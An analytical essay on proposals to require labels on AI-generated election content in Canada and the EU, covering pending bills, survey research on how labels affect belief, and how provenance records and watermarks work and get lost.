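Perrault first recommended compulsory labels in 2024. On 7 May 2026 he asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs to amend Bill C-25 to require them on all electoral communications that contain AI-generated content. He accepted that campaigns can have "perfectly valid reasons" for using such content, but thought the potential for deception was great enough that voters should know when it is used. He also pointed out that the House's heritage committee had recently recommended standardized, visible labels on all fully synthetic content, political or not.

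He returned to the subject on 3 November, after the bill had become law without the labels. In Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer before the Standing Committee* (2026), he presents labels as part of a broader effort to make online information more transparent. A label shows whether a picture is synthetic but not who sent it, so he also wants parties, candidates and third parties to identify themselves in all their electoral communications. The law now requires this only for election advertising, which generally doesn't include videos that a party posts on its own account without paying to promote them.

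In the Senate on 16 June, Senator Raymonde Saint-Germain had asked for the government's position on labels. Mohamed replied that ministers had considered Perrault's recommendation. She said labels raised "complex technical and administrative questions" and overlapped with digital policy and the regulation of platforms. The government had preferred safeguards that officials could enforce as soon as the bill received royal assent. Earlier that day, however, Mohamed had told senators that the challenge with a deepfake was whether the voter knew it was a fraud, which is close to Perrault's argument. She suggested that future parliaments might consider disclosure rules and watermarks.

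Her answer is more convincing for platforms than for campaigns. A platform has to work out where millions of uploads came from, but a campaign usually knows whether it used an image generator. Campaigns already have to state who authorised their advertisements, and adding a second line of text wouldn't be much harder. Parliament could have put the new duty beside the existing one in Part 16 of the Canada Elections Act. The Commissioner could then have enforced it with her administrative fines and summons power, which she can't use to enforce the deepfake ban.

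### What should need a label?

Deciding what needs a label is the harder problem for a campaign rule. A campaign might use AI to draft an email, translate a leaflet, remove traffic noise from a speech or invent a hospital scene. If all four need labels, nearly every message will carry one and voters will learn to ignore them. If the rule covers only "substantial" changes, campaigns and investigators will argue over which changes qualify.

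In 2024, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose embedded data showed that someone had used an AI tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and within months Meta changed it to the vaguer "AI info".

In testimony published by the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions, Chris Tenove said he expected a labelling rule to be difficult to enforce. His more basic objection was that the problem is misleading content, not AI. The hospital advertisement illustrates this. If the party had photographed actors lying on the floor, the picture would have been just as misleading but wouldn't have needed an AI label. A party that used AI to draw a realistic maple tree for its leaflet would need a label, even though it wouldn't matter whether the tree was real.

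His objection is strong against a rule covering any use of AI, but weaker against one limited to realistic pictures, video and sound in campaign material. Staging a convincing scene takes actors, a location and people who might talk about it later, while generating one with AI takes a few minutes. Viewers also can't reliably recognise the result as synthetic, so a label gives them information they couldn't get by looking more closely.

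Enforcement would be difficult even against a known campaign, because an investigator would have to prove that it used AI. Detection software wouldn't prove this, but the designer's files and invoices might. Only honest campaigns would comply willingly. A fine could still influence a registered party, which has officers, accounts and a reputation, though it wouldn't deter an anonymous forger.

### Do labels change what people believe?

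Labels usually make people less likely to believe what a synthetic picture or video seems to show. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. All the labels tested reduced belief in the claims presented, whether they described how the content was made or warned that it could mislead. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

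A label doesn't fully cancel a deepfake's effect. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, even an explicit warning before the video removed only part of that effect. Most campaign labels would be less prominent than that warning and would appear alongside the picture rather than before it.

Labels seem to have much less effect when AI has written an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this, although most participants believed them.

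These results are reasonably consistent. A video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if the event happened, so learning that the video is synthetic removes most of the reason to believe it. But learning who wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't change how good the argument is. This difference is a reason to leave text out of a labelling rule, or at least to treat it as less urgent than pictures and sound.

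Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people thought the false headlines without warnings were more accurate than they otherwise would have. People apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels made false claims illustrated with AI-generated images less credible, as intended, but they did the same to true claims illustrated with such images. Participants who saw labels on other posts also found false claims illustrated with real photographs more credible.

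The last result is about misused photographs, but many viewers can't tell a good deepfake from a photograph, so the effect would probably be the same for an unlabelled deepfake. This is a serious problem for a rule that only known campaigns obey, because if voters get used to seeing labels on AI-generated advertisements, the anonymous video of the leader quitting may look more genuine without one.

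The drop in belief in true claims is a problem for campaigns too. If a party illustrates accurate figures on hospital waiting times with a labelled AI picture, people may trust the figures less. The party could use a real photograph instead, which many voters would presumably prefer anyway, but a less scrupulous party might drop the label.

### How labels work and how they get lost

A visible label is text or a symbol on the picture or next to it on the screen. Anyone can crop the label out or repost the picture without it. Technology companies therefore also put information inside the file, where software can read it and generate a new label wherever the file appears.

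The main standard for labelling synthetic content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the standard, an image generator attaches a record to each picture stating which tool made it and that the tool used AI. The record also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that changes if anyone alters it. The generator then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A platform can check the signature against the developer's public certificate and recalculate the hash. If both match, the record is genuine and nobody has changed the picture since the generator signed it.

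Such a record is evidence of where a file came from, but not of whether the scene it shows is real. If someone uses a camera that supports the standard to photograph a deepfake on a screen, the camera will sign the photograph as one it took.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms and messaging services discard embedded data when they compress an upload. A forger can also delete the record. Most genuine photographs have never had one, so a missing record doesn't show whether an image is genuine. Platforms don't always show the record even when they receive it. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with an embedded record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

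A watermark consists of tiny changes that the generator makes to the pixels or sound, which people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID works this way. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, cropping and ordinary compression, but heavy editing or a deliberate attack can remove it. A detector usually recognises only the marks it was built to find. Anyone running an openly available model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off.

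A watermark can also end up on a genuine photograph. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a candidate meeting a lobbyist. The candidate's aide could use an AI image editor to brighten one corner, and the software might add its watermark to the new copy. The aide could then cite the watermark as proof that the meeting never took place. Careful reporters would look for the original file, but the trick could work for a day or two.

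### What Bill C-34 would require

Six days before Mohamed answered Saint-Germain, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. Section 37 of the main statute in the bill would require social media companies to take adequate measures to label synthetic content, as far as is reasonable. Mohamed didn't mention this proposed rule in her reply.

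The bill's definition of "synthetic content" is narrower than Perrault's. It covers only pictures, video and sound that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording, so it excludes AI-written text. In other ways it is broader than section 480.1, because it includes realistic fakes of any person, object, place or event and doesn't require an intent to mislead. The hospital corridor, an endorsement by a fake premier and an invented video of stolen ballots could all qualify, although the deepfake ban covers the first two poorly, if at all, and often misses the third.

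Companies would only have to label content that meets criteria set in future regulations. In deciding whether a company has done enough, the Commission would consider how well its measures work, how often they mislabel real content, what is technically feasible, and the company's size and resources.

Platforms that relied on detection software would often make mistakes. The program that Livernoche and colleagues used on posts from the 2025 election rarely flagged a real picture, but real pictures greatly outnumbered fakes. In a thousand images with the same mix, it would correctly label about 51 fakes, miss about 15 and wrongly label seven or eight real pictures, so about one label in eight would be wrong. These figures predate the newest image generators.

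Embedded records and watermarks would make synthetic content easier to label, but the bill doesn't require companies that make image generators to add them. It also doesn't cover private messages or phone calls, so it wouldn't have required a label on a call like the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. Section 37 sets no deadline for labelling a video, so one posted two days before the vote could go unlabelled until after it. The bill would require companies to let users flag harmful content, but its list of harmful content doesn't include political deepfakes.

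McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a client bulletin by a Canadian law firm, gives two ceilings for penalties under the bill: $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and $20 million or 5%. Penalties that large would give platforms good reason to label too much rather than too little, which is presumably why the Commission would have to consider wrongly labelled content.

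Bill C-34 is still some way from becoming law. The heritage committee was due to begin at least 16 hours of hearings in the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). By 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Debate has focused mainly on banning social media accounts for children under 16 and how to define hate, with much less attention to labels.

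Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues, including the criteria for labels, to later regulations. Even after the bill passes, campaigns and voters won't know which content needs a label until the government writes those regulations.

Perrault told MPs on 3 November that he understood his recommendation to be within the scope of Bill C-34, but the bill covers only part of it. The bill would require platforms to label a party's realistic AI video, but it wouldn't require the party to label it, and it wouldn't apply to the same video on television or the party's own website. His proposal applies to campaigns directly, and he said election communications were the area where Parliament should pursue labels "more aggressively".

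### Bill C-277 and Saskatchewan's bill

Liberal MP Michael Coteau proposed a different rule for platforms in a private member's bill introduced on 6 May 2026. His bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-277* (2026), would require online platforms of any size to have a process for identifying deepfakes, including a way for users to report them, and to take reasonable steps to ensure that each one is clearly identified. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

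The bill covers only AI-made or AI-edited recordings of individuals, so it wouldn't cover the hospital corridor or the stolen ballots. Platforms would also have to remove any deepfake that may cause "significant harm", which includes humiliation and damage to reputation. Political satire often aims to humiliate politicians, so a platform might delete a realistic sketch even if the comedian had labelled it properly.

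A bill that Saskatchewan's government introduced on 17 November would instead make creators responsible for clearly marking AI content that people could reasonably believe is authentic, according to Simes (2026), in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public*. Victims of deceptive content could seek compensation, and courts could order its creators to destroy it and take it down. Parody and satire would remain legal as long as they weren't manipulative.

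The provincial bill could help people whom section 480.1 leaves out, because it isn't specifically about elections. Premier Scott Moe, for example, has complained about deepfakes that use his likeness to promote cryptocurrency schemes. But a court can't order a creator to do anything until somebody identifies them. When reporters asked whether the province was trying to find who made the Moe deepfakes, Justice Minister Tim McLeod said he couldn't discuss details.

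### The European Union's rule

The European Union already has a labelling law. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

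These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, and Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* instead gives the date as 2 December 2026. The later date appears to apply to suppliers whose systems were already on the market in August. Amendments that the European Parliament approved in June gave them extra time to add machine-readable marks.

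The definition of a deepfake in the European Union's AI Act resembles Bill C-34's definition of synthetic content, since it includes realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. Under the Act, the maker of an evidently artistic or satirical work must still disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits.

The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A party's advertising agency would have to label the hospital corridor, but a private citizen who posted a fake of a party leader as a hobby might not have to. The file might still contain the supplier's mark if the citizen hadn't removed it.

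A company that sells the same image generator in Paris and Toronto may find it simpler to add that mark to every picture than to maintain two versions. If Bill C-34 passes, Canadian platforms could use the marks to decide what to label, although Canada would not have required companies to add them.
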